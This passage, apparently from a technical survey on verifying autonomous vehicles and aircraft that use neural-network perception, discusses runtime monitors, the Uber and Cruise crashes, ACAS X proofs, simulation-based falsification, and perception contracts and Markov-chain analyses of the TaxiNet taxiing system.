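**Checks on listed conditions** compare measurements with the ODD. In the landing experiment, the monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply in flight. It does not check the weather because the image collection has no weather data. This kind of monitor misses any condition that is not listed or not measured. It also raises an alarm whenever a limit is crossed, even if the network is still working well, although the guarantee has lapsed by then. The warning can come early if the change is predictable, as when Uber's software alerted the driver before the car reached the edge of the mapped area, but not if the change is sudden, such as a bank of fog.

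**Out-of-distribution detection** checks whether an input resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues' version calculates four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training set. This suits covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same, as when a camera system trained by day runs at night. But it can easily accept an image of ordinary brightness that contains an unfamiliar object.

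Other detectors use values from inside the network. Dario and colleagues record the values in its last layer for correct detections during training, group them and draw a box around each group. They flag later detections as suspect if their values lie outside every box. They classify this as a separate kind of monitor, because an unusual value may come from a strange image or from the network's own error. Either way, the alarm comes just before or just after the network has processed the current image. It applies to that image and does not forecast the next one.

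**Checks on a derived environment assumption** evaluate the condition Ψ from introspective modelling. They can warn a set number of steps before a possible failure if the models of the system and its sensors are right. Ψ is sufficient for safety but may not be necessary, so it can be false when there is no danger. In Seshia's lane example, the alarm goes off when a car 40 metres ahead drifts sideways at 0.6 m/s, even if the car then straightens up and never leaves its lane.

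For the car in Tempe, a suitable Ψ might have been that no object that the software treats as stationary is moving towards the car's lane. That condition probably failed several seconds before impact. But the software's tracking lost an object's earlier positions whenever the object's class changed, so a monitor would have needed its own record of them.

Dario and colleagues did not test a monitor of this third kind. They ran the other monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not seen in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them, by a strict standard for how closely it had to outline the runway. Dividing their results by the numbers of wrong and correct outputs gives these rates:

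| Monitor | Share of wrong outputs rejected | Share of correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Listed conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same figure in both columns, and the first two monitors nearly do. Only the monitor that examines the inside of the network does clearly better. Dario and colleagues see the monitors as complementary because their gains nearly add up, but the gains of unrelated random monitors would add up in much the same way. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

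Degrading the images changed the ranking. With the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, while the monitor inside the network caught only 6% of the errors. But with a medium level of blur that imitates frosted glass, the image-property monitor caught just 16% of the errors. The check on listed conditions could not detect any of the degradation, since the aircraft's position and attitude had not changed.

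### Why most alarms can be false

In the undegraded test, about one alarm in four pointed to a real error. That share depends on how often the network is wrong, and a network fit for service would have to be wrong far less than 20% of the time. Suppose that it fails on one image in 1,000 and that the three monitors together keep the rates in the last row of the table. Out of 100,000 images:

- the network is wrong on 100, and the monitors reject 48 of these;
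- it is right on 99,900, and the monitors reject about 39,000 of these.

Only about one alarm in 800 is then genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitors would have to reject no more than 0.05% of correct outputs instead of 39%.

Hodge and colleagues sensibly recommend setting numerical targets for both detection and false alarms, but the targets have to take the expected error rate into account. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than one might hope, because successive images are similar and tend to trigger the same false alarm. Waiting also takes time. Uber's system similarly accepted a one-second delay to reduce false alarms, and in Tempe that delay took up most of the 1.2 seconds that remained before the collision.

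### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent, which found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed.

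According to Exponent's analysis, which Cruise released with the law firm's report, the software predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian and checked whether either would cross the Cruise car's path. It did not check whether the two might collide with each other. This may have made no difference to the car's first impact with the pedestrian, because avoiding it would have required braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, which was just when the pedestrian landed in the car's lane.

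The dragging had other causes. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that tracked nearby objects detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore recorded a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over rather than make an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its map. While the pedestrian was under the car, the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, so its model of the scene did not include a person under the car.

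A limit on weather or road type would not have helped here. Better sensors might not have been necessary either, since her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software did not turn those readings into a variable that a monitor could check. A check on the car's own condition finally stopped it. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the software treated this as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest three seconds later.

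## How much detail does the model need?

Cruise's software never checked whether two other road users might collide, which seems to be a reason to put more detail in the model. In a proof, though, every detail that restricts what the environment can do is an assumption about the world that may be wrong. A coarse model requires few such assumptions, but it may produce so many spurious counterexamples that nobody ever reaches a proof.

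Engineers call a model sound if it over-approximates the real environment, meaning that it allows everything the environment can do, and precise if it allows little else. Adding bounds or probabilities usually makes a model more precise but risks making it unsound.

### A car that may cut in

Suppose a self-driving car travels at 20 m/s. Ahead of it in the next lane is another car at 15 m/s, whose driver may cut in. The self-driving car reacts to a cut-in after half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to react and 25 metres to brake, 35 in all. Φ requires the gap between the two cars to stay above zero. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

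The first model allows the other car to do anything except reverse. It can enter the lane at any distance and instantly change its speed by any amount. The verifier returns "no", with a counterexample in which the other car appears one metre ahead and stops instantly. No real car can do that, so the counterexample is spurious. The model is still useful for showing that a cut-in more than 35 metres ahead is harmless whatever the other driver does next.

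In the second model, the other car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and cuts in only if it is at least 25 metres ahead. Even if its driver brakes fully at once, it travels another 14 metres before it stops. The self-driving car is faster throughout, so the gap is smallest at the end, when it equals the initial gap plus those 14 metres minus the 35 metres the self-driving car travels. Any cut-in more than 21 metres ahead is therefore safe, so the verifier returns "yes". If the modeller had set the minimum cut-in distance at 15 metres, the verifier would have returned "no", with a counterexample that a real driver could easily produce.

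The third model keeps the 15 metres and adds probabilities. In each encounter, the other driver cuts in less than 21 metres ahead with probability 0.02. After any cut-in, the driver brakes fully with probability 0.01 and otherwise holds a steady speed. A tight cut-in is harmless without the braking, because the self-driving car closes only about 4 metres before it has slowed to 15 m/s. A collision needs both events, which occur together with probability 0.02 × 0.01, or in one encounter in 5,000. If the requirement is Pr(Φ) ≥ 0.999, the verifier returns "yes".

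That multiplication assumes the two events are independent, and they may well not be. A driver may squeeze into a small gap because an exit is coming up, and then brake for it. If full braking is ten times as likely after a tight cut-in, the cars collide in one encounter in 500 and the answer changes to "no". The verifier's output would not show that the modeller's assumption was wrong.

### Choices and chances in one model

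Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry advised using probabilities where modellers can estimate them reliably and non-determinism everywhere else. Suppose recordings show how often drivers brake fully just after changing lanes, but nobody has data on how closely people cut in ahead of self-driving cars. The modeller can then build an MDP in which an adversary chooses the gap and full braking occurs with the recorded probability. The adversary's best strategy is to cut in 15 metres ahead every time, so the minimum of Pr(Φ) is 0.99.

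| Model | Gap at the cut-in | Braking afterwards | Does Φ hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything allowed | Any | Any, even an instant stop | No |
| Bounded | At least 25 m | At most 8 m/s² | Yes |
| Bounded more loosely | At least 15 m | At most 8 m/s² | No |
| Probabilistic, independent events | At least 15 m, under 21 m with probability 0.02 | Full with probability 0.01 | Yes (0.9998) |
| Probabilistic, dependent events | As above | Full with probability 0.1 after a tight cut-in | No (0.998) |
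| Mixed | At least 15 m, chosen by an adversary | Full with probability 0.01 | No (0.99) |

The mixed model is pessimistic, but it avoids using a number that nobody had. Its result still depends on the 0.01, which has to be accurate for tight cut-ins specifically, because an average over all lane changes could be far too low. An interval MDP would let the modeller enter a range instead of a single value. If the upper end of that range were 0.1, the guarantee would fall to 0.9.

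### Adding detail only where a failure demands it

Modellers do not have to decide on the level of detail in advance. In counterexample-guided refinement, they start with a coarse model and let the verifier's failures show them what to add:

1. Run the verifier on a model that allows too much.
2. If it returns "yes", stop, since the proof also covers the real environment.
3. If it returns a counterexample, check whether this could really happen.
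4. If it could, change the system or narrow the claim.
5. If it could not, find the missing fact that made it possible, add only that fact, and start again.

In the cut-in example, the modeller adds a limit on braking to rule out the instant stop. In the next counterexample, the other car cuts in one metre ahead and brakes within that limit. This is reckless but possible, so adding accurate physical detail cannot remove it. The engineers can make the self-driving car slow down beside slower traffic, or state the 25 metres as an assumption and monitor whether it holds. None of this requires the model to include the other car's weight, tyres or steering.

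For a chip or a program, a computer can carry out step 3 by replaying the counterexample on the full design. Traffic has no full design, so a person has to judge what is possible. An engineer who has seen many absurd counterexamples may reject one that is unlikely but possible. The model would then leave out something that real drivers do, and a later "yes" would no longer be a proof about the road.

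### Searching a detailed model for failures

No verifier can handle a model that includes realistic camera images and a large neural network. Engineers can still run such a model in a simulator and look for failures. Scenic, a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, lets them describe the environment for such runs. In ordinary words instead of Scenic's own notation, a program for the cut-in might read:

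```
the self-driving car drives at 20 m/s on a two-lane road
another car, of a random make and colour, drives at 15 m/s
    in the next lane, 15 to 40 metres ahead
    (every distance is equally likely)
the time of day is random
the other car changes lanes
with probability 0.01 it then brakes fully
require: the road is straight for the next 100 metres
```

Scenic is a probabilistic language, so the program describes a distribution of situations. Each time the program runs, Scenic picks one distance, one colour and so on, and a driving simulator simulates the result. If the situation violates the condition in the "require" line, Scenic discards it and draws another.

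*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Scenic, in which users have to spell out how events unfold, with OpenSCENARIO DSL, in which they can state just the intended result. The paper's overtaking scenario requires one car to start 10 to 20 metres behind another, pass it on the left and finish 5 to 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The paper's tool, RoadLogic, searches for a plan that meets these requirements, turns it into drivable paths and checks that the simulated cars overtook as described.

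The VerifAI toolkit uses Scenic programs for falsification, the kind of search that Dreossi and colleagues applied to the automatic brake. It picks values for the environment's parameters, simulates a run, scores it and uses the score to pick the next values. The score, called robustness, measures how close the run came to violating Φ. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, explain it as how much one could disturb a run before it broke the specification.

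For the cut-in, the score is the smallest gap between the cars during the run. If the other car brakes fully after cutting in 40 metres ahead, the smallest gap is 19 metres. At 30 metres ahead it is 9 metres, and at 22 it is about 1. An optimiser that follows the falling scores to shorter distances will soon get below 21 metres and find the collision.

Bayesian optimisation chooses the next values by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far and picking the most promising point. The cross-entropy method gradually shifts its random sampling towards regions with low scores. Elimelech and colleagues point out that these techniques expect parameters that vary continuously, but the other driver's decision to brake is a yes or no. If the other car holds its speed, a cut-in at 22 metres leaves a comfortable 18 metres, and the score doesn't indicate that braking would use up nearly all of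 it. Elimelech and colleagues' method changes the environment a little at a time and re-simulates only the part of the run that the change affects. It outperformed the alternatives in their tests on a simulated car that used a neural network to avoid obstacles.

A search that finds no failure proves nothing about the cases it did not sample. In the program above, about one run in 420 ends in a collision, assuming that the camera always works. Someone who ran it 200 times at random would have a 62% chance of seeing no collisions. Random runs can still support a statistical bound on the failure rate, provided the program's probabilities match those on the road. An optimiser's runs do not support such a bound, because it seeks out bad cases and the share of its runs that fail does not show how common those cases are. Any failure it finds may also be an artefact of the simulator, which is one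 reason researchers have repeated Scenic scenarios on a test track.

### Two models of the same encounter

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed it. The designers of ACAS X and the researchers who later examined it used very different models of the same encounters.

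The designers of ACAS X had to allow for uncertainty. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) lists noisy sensors and varying pilot behaviour among the main difficulties. The designers therefore used an MDP, with a large penalty for a near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and a small one for each advisory, or instruction to the pilot. An optimisation program calculated the expected score of every advisory in every state and stored the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation, interpolates between the stored values and, with some additional rules, issues the advisory with the best score.

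The table gives the best advice on average if the MDP and the penalties are right. One weak point is how the MDP models the pilot's response. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer write in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that earlier work optimised the advice for pilots who respond to every alert in the same predictable way, which can make the system less safe when real pilots don't. They extended the method to pilots who respond with some probability. Developers also test the system on simulated encounters, some of which come from recorded flights. These tests total billions of virtual flight hours, according to *ACAS X*, a web page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC.

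Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, built a second model without probabilities. It is a hybrid model, which combines discrete events, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion described by differential equations. It rests on these assumptions:

- Seen from above, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed.
- The other aircraft, called the intruder, climbs or descends at a constant rate.
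- The pilot begins to comply within a fixed delay, which is 5 seconds for a first advisory and 3 seconds for a stronger one.
- The pilot then accelerates up or down at g/4 or more (g/3 for a stronger advisory) until the aircraft reaches the advised rate, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.
- Before complying, the pilot may accelerate in either direction up to a limit, typically g/2.

The pilot can do anything within these limits. For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues derived a condition on the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. They then used a theorem prover to show that no near mid-air collision can occur if every advisory meets its condition.

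The freedom of the pilot makes a great difference to the result. Suppose both aircraft are in level flight at the same height, and the pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The formulas in the paper give the following times for the aircraft to get 100 feet above the intruder:

| Pilot's behaviour | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Complies at once | 5.6 seconds |
| Flies level for 5 seconds, then complies | 10.6 seconds |
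| Accelerates downwards at g/2 for 5 seconds, then complies | About 45 seconds |

If the proof covers the third pilot, the advisory must be rejected unless 45 seconds remain. Jeannin and colleagues concede that this pilot's behaviour may be unrealistic.

They then compared their conditions with the table from one development version of ACAS X. Of the roughly 196 billion stored states in which no advisory was yet in force, between 14.8 and 15.5 billion (nearly 8%) were counterexamples, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. In each counterexample, the table's advisory broke the condition although another advisory would have met it. The designers regarded many of these as false alarms. ACAS X avoids disturbing pilots early in an encounter, so it often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary, but the first proof had required every advisory to be safe even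 if the pilot followed it forever.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore added the missing detail, much as in counterexample-guided refinement, but with the designers' feedback in place of an automatic check. They called an advisory "safeable" if it was safe or if a later advisory could still make it so. They proved a new condition for this weaker property and checked it on all 648 billion stored states, which took a computer cluster about eight days. This time they found between 32 and 899 million counterexamples, at most 0.14% of the states. Some of these may be harmless too, since the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

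The counts are also a poor measure of danger because they include a state only if some other advisory would have met the condition. When the assumed delay is longer, more states have no provably safe advisory, and these drop out of the count. In the first comparison, with accelerations of up to g/2 allowed, the number of such states rose from 10.4 to 13.5 billion as the delay went from zero to 5 seconds.

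Some of the counterexamples revealed bad advice. In one from the first comparison, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approach each other at 200 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descends at 1,500 feet per minute, while the pilot's aircraft climbs at 1,980. If neither pilot acts, the pilot's aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the intruder 20 seconds later. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed by levelling off with an acceleration of g/4 would pass the intruder with about 30 feet of vertical separation, unless a later advisory changed the manoeuvre. The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulation and was already correcting it.

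In one counterexample from the second comparison, a later advisory would come too late to help. An aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. ACAS X can request a descent of at most 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to get out of the way, and by then it is also too late to climb. An initial "do not descend" would have been safeable, because stronger advisories to climb could have followed it in time.

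Jeannin and colleagues say that this comparison tested the table and did not prove that ACAS X is safe. They checked only the stored points, not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them, and assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft were. Their theorem also assumes that pilots comply, so it does not cover a crew that obeys the air traffic controller instead of the device. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control had given conflicting instructions. The theorem further assumes that the intruder does not change its rate of climb. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops this last assumption and treats the encounter as a game in which both pilots make their own decisions.

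Much of the hybrid model's value came from its independence from the designers' model. Other researchers had already analysed ACAS X with an MDP based on the designers' own, and Jeannin and colleagues object that such an analysis relies on many of the designers' assumptions. But nobody could have designed the table from the hybrid model alone, because it doesn't penalise interrupting a pilot and so gives no reason to prefer a mild advisory to a drastic one when both are safe.

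### What a crude simulator can find

A proof needs a model that includes everything relevant, but a search for bugs can succeed with a model that is plainly wrong. Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2017), in *Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?*, studied 33 bugs in the navigation software of Mana, an experimental robot for rough terrain. They collected the bugs from the code's change history and analysed each one's trigger and effect. They concluded that a low-fidelity simulation was enough to reproduce all but one. The exception involved mechanical vibration, which the simulation did not include.

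This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, but the sample contains only bugs that programmers had already noticed and fixed, so it cannot show how many others a simulator would miss. Reproducing a known bug is also easier than finding an unknown one, because a tester who does not know about the bug still has to generate the right terrain and check for the right symptom. Finally, programmers could correct these mistakes by editing the code, whereas a neural network's failure to recognise a car in dim light may depend on visual detail that a crude simulator lacks.

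*The virtual lands of Oz* describes a harder test, on a commercial robot that weeds vegetable fields. The simulator treated the robot's wheels as plain cylinders and ignored friction with the ground. The researchers generated virtual fields at random and analysed the failures before they learned what the manufacturer had found in field tests. The simulation reproduced three of the five problems found in those tests, including a faulty U-turn that caused most of the failures in the field. The researchers detected one of the three only after they knew what to look for and had improved an automatic check. The simulation also showed that the robot sometimes needed more room to turn than its specification allowed, which the field testers had not noticed.

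The two problems it missed were a robot that skidded and stopped outside the field, and a camera error that made one marker stake look like two. The simulator did not model friction, so it could not reproduce the skid, and its images were too clean to reproduce the camera error. It also produced spurious failures, such as a robot that briefly went too fast downhill, which the real one cannot do. How much detail a model needs therefore depends on the claim it has to support. Even without friction, this simulator was good enough to show that the robot's U-turns were faulty, but it could not have supported any claim about where the robot stops on slippery soil.

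## How can a camera and a neural network be modelled?

The weeding robot's simulator did not reveal a camera error because its images were too clean. More realistic images would help in a search for bugs, but a proof has to cover every image that the camera might deliver. Engineers therefore usually replace both the camera and the network with a perception abstraction, a small model that maps the true state of the system directly to the estimates that the network might produce.

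Much of this work uses the same test case, TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a picture of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller turns the two estimates into steering commands. Φ requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centreline and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

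### Why the image is hard to model

The picture depends on the true state x and on everything else that affects its pixels, such as light, rain and tyre marks. If e stands for these other factors, the camera is a function s(x, e), and the network's estimate is h(s(x, e)). Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, point out that engineers may not know all the factors that belong in e, whether they stay constant, or how they change the picture. They conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything about s.

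The network h is at least a known function, but a very large one. TaxiNet has 24 layers, and each colour picture consists of 216,000 numbers. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) states that verification tools for neural networks can handle only networks of modest size and cover only part of the possible inputs. A tool may show that slight changes to one daylight picture leave the estimate almost unchanged, but that result does not cover the same taxiway at dusk.

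Some researchers model the pictures with a second neural network that generates them. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, apply this to an automatic brake that uses pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an existing generator of greyscale pictures, their verifier proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. For colour pictures, they built a new generator whose inputs include a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. They have settled more than 80% of the cells for that version. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces, so the proofs apply only to generated pictures.

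### What the controller can tolerate

Păsăreanu and colleagues separate the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, which engineers can model well, from the camera and the network, which they can't. Then, without modelling images, they compute which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe, whatever produces them.

Their coarsest model divides the taxiway into three bands (left, centre and right) and has three headings (left, straight and right). At each step, the controller steers left, steers right or goes straight on. Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight. If a wrong estimate makes the controller steer right, the aircraft ends up in the right-hand band, heading right. Only a left turn is safe from there, because going straight on takes the aircraft off the taxiway and another right turn takes its heading past 35 degrees.

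The algorithm finds all such constraints:

1. Check the system with perfect estimates. If Φ fails even then, the fault lies in the controller.
2. Now allow any estimate at any time, however wrong, and mark every situation that violates Φ as an error.
3. Work backwards from the errors. If a step that perception cannot prevent, such as the aircraft's own movement, leads from a situation to an error, mark that situation as an error too.
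4. Merge situations that the available information cannot tell apart. If any of them is an error, mark the merged situation as an error.
5. Delete the errors. The graph that remains is the assumption.

If the assumption may refer to both the true states and the estimates, it is the weakest one. Any camera and network that satisfy it keep the aircraft safe, and any that violate it can make Φ fail.

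From this version the researchers also extract requirements for single pictures. For example, when the aircraft is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable:

- near the line, heading right;
- far to the right, heading straight;
- far to the right, heading right.

All three estimates make the controller turn left. So the network can be off by one band in distance or one step in heading here, but not both, and it must not mistake right for left in either. The first two estimates would count as mistakes in ordinary accuracy figures.

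### A monitor that has only the estimates

In operation, the system has no access to its true state, so a run-time monitor needs an assumption about the estimates alone. In general, this assumption has to be more restrictive than one that can also refer to the true state. Suppose the aircraft is heading straight, but the monitor cannot determine whether it is in the left-hand or the right-hand band. A left turn is safe in one band and unsafe in the other, and so is a right turn. The monitor therefore has to reject every estimate that would cause a turn, although the aircraft needs to turn to get back to the centre. A monitor that had the true position would allow the turn towards the centre. For some systems, no condition on the estimates is enough to guarantee safety, and the assumption then rules out every estimate.

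The TaxiNet monitor is much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft. With three distance bands, the monitor has 7 states and the model has 99. With 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states and the monitor has 301. A laptop computed this monitor in 82 seconds.

With n bands, the monitor has 3n − 2 states, exactly the number of safe combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. The model fixes where the aircraft starts and gives every command a single outcome, so the monitor can work out the true position from the commands that the estimates trigger, and it loses nothing by not having the true state. On a real taxiway, wind or a slipping tyre moves the aircraft without any command, and the monitor would then track the wrong position. If the model allowed for such disturbances, several true positions would fit the same estimates, and the monitor would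 have to be stricter.

When an estimate violates the assumption, the system aborts. Păsăreanu and colleagues compared two versions of the network and found that the probability of a violation tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. The error rates they publish for the three-band model imply a probability of 8% by the second estimate, 22% by the fourth and 49% by the tenth. A monitor like this one causes many interruptions but protects an aircraft on a taxiway, which can usually stop safely, unlike an aircraft about to land.

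### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois also asks what perception must achieve, but takes the actual network into account. The magazine Nautilus compares the idea to driving with a faulty speedometer. If you know it is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, you can avoid speeding by keeping the needle at least 5 below the limit.

A perception contract is a map M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

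- Conformance: for every state x and every condition e in a chosen range, the network's actual estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: Φ holds if the controller may receive any estimate in M(x) whenever the true state is x.

Larger sets make conformance easier but correctness harder. The permitted error also varies with the state. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) explains that a car in the middle of its lane and aligned with the road can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge or at an angle.

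Engineers can prove correctness with ordinary verification tools, but they can only test conformance, because there is no formal description of which pictures belong to which state. Hsieh and colleagues chose the largest sets that kept the system safe and then measured how often the network's estimates fell inside them. For a lane-keeping car and a farm robot, that rate exceeded 90% in some conditions but was low in parts of the state space. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises this approach for relying on measured precision without a formal bound on how often the sets contain the estimate.

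Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, supply such a bound. They fit the sets to data first and check safety afterwards. If a share p̂ of n random samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

About 15,000 samples reduce the margin to one percentage point at 95% confidence. Strictly, the formula requires a contract fixed before the samples are drawn. The published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so a careful user would test the contract on fresh ones.

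The definition requires every estimate to conform, so a high share is not enough. If 99% of estimates conform and the errors are independent, then at 20 pictures a second there is a 63% chance that at least one estimate breaks the contract within five seconds. Most such estimates may do no harm, but the proof does not cover a run that contains one.

If the contract is too loose to prove safety, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample. For an automated landing system, it found that a low sun might make the landing unsafe. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extend the method to show that the aircraft converges to its intended glide path. They applied it to simulated images with varying light and sun position, and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with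 varying light and snow. The result is in effect an operational design domain derived from a proof instead of written by hand, although it can only be expressed in the few quantities that the researchers varied.

Contracts run into the same difficulty at run time as the TaxiNet assumption, since M(x) depends on the unknown x. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, turn the contract around. Given an estimate y, they calculate all the true states that could have produced it,

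M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) },

and let the controller act as if the riskiest of these were true. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in safety violations, this prevented the violation in 33, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to imperfect conformance. They had learned the inverse map from data, and it did not always contain the true state.

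### Measuring how perception errs

A contract has nothing to say about how likely a failure is once the network breaks it. For that, engineers need to know how often the network makes each kind of error. In a second paper on TaxiNet, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran the network on 11,108 test pictures from Boeing and counted the results in a confusion matrix, a table of true values against estimates. For the heading, it looks like this:

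| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages become the perception abstraction. If α(s, ŝ) is the probability that the network returns the estimate ŝ when the true state is s, then

α(s, ŝ) = (pictures of s with estimate ŝ) / (all pictures of s).

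This model does not grow with the size of the network, and building it requires no access to the network's internals. Since the controller and the aircraft's movement are deterministic, combining them with α gives a Markov chain. The probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum of α(s, ŝ) over all estimates ŝ for which the controller's command takes the aircraft from s to s′.

Take an aircraft that is exactly where it should be, on the centreline and heading straight. This paper uses five distance bands, and the network estimates a central position correctly 84.2% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities for distance and heading, which the researchers treat as independent for simplicity, and adding up the estimates that lead to each command gives:

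- go straight on: 61%;
- turn right: 27%;
- turn left: 12%.

At each step the aircraft has a 39% chance of leaving the correct course, but later estimates may bring it back. A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely this is in less than a second, even for 30 steps.

The network's estimates are worst far from the line, where accuracy matters most. In the outermost band on the left, between 4.8 and 8 metres from the line, the network placed the aircraft correctly in only 101 of 398 pictures, and in 152 it placed the aircraft in the centre. The researchers think most of the training pictures came from aircraft following the line. The test set also has relatively few pictures from the outer bands, so the probabilities that determine whether an aircraft recovers are estimated from the least data. Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute confidence intervals to account for such limited samples.

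They then add a guard that checks the values inside the network for patterns typical of large errors. Of the 11,108 pictures, 82.1% pass. Heading accuracy is 76% for these pictures, compared with 70% for all pictures, and the modelled probability of leaving the taxiway is lower.

### Bright and dark taxiways

Boeing's test set mixes pictures taken in different light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides it into bright and dark pictures. It reports that TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

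The network's errors on dark pictures are also biased towards a left heading. When the aircraft was on the centreline and heading straight, the network's estimate was correct for 964 bright pictures and was a left heading for 44. For dark pictures, it was correct for 499 and was a left heading for 621. A controller that acts on those estimates keeps steering the aircraft to the right.

The researchers built one Markov chain for each kind of light and a third from the pooled pictures. They followed the aircraft through two segments of 20 steps each and calculated the highest probability of an error, where the aircraft strays too far from the line or points too far away from it. In the first column of results, the aircraft starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9. In the second, it starts within 4.8 metres of the line, at any heading, again with probability at least 0.9.

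| Light in the two segments | Centred and straight | Within 4.8 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 |

With a good start, the pooled figure is ten times the true figure for an aircraft in bright light and little more than half the true figure for one in the dark. The pooled chain would be correct only if the light changed at random at every step. Pooling distorts the average across many aircraft far less. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the pictures are bright, and if 43% of aircraft taxied in constant bright light and the rest in constant darkness, about 33% would fail. But someone with only the pooled figure could not tell that nearly all these failures happen in the dark, or that the system might be acceptable if a rule banned its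 use in the dark.

The order of lighting conditions also matters. Starting in the dark and ending in bright light is worse than the reverse, especially after a poor start, probably because an aircraft that starts in bright light can correct its position before the difficult segment begins.

### When nobody knows the order of conditions

A designer usually cannot predict when clouds will darken a taxiway. Watson and colleagues therefore derive a bound that covers any order of the listed conditions. It requires a set of starting distributions, which they call φ, and a number ε, such that the following holds for every condition:

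- from any start in φ, the probability of an error during one segment is at most ε;
- if no error occurs, the aircraft's distribution at the end of the segment is again in φ.

Each segment then begins from a permitted start, whatever the light was before. The probability of surviving a segment is at least 1 − ε, so the probability of surviving k of them is at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, and the probability of an error is at most

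1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

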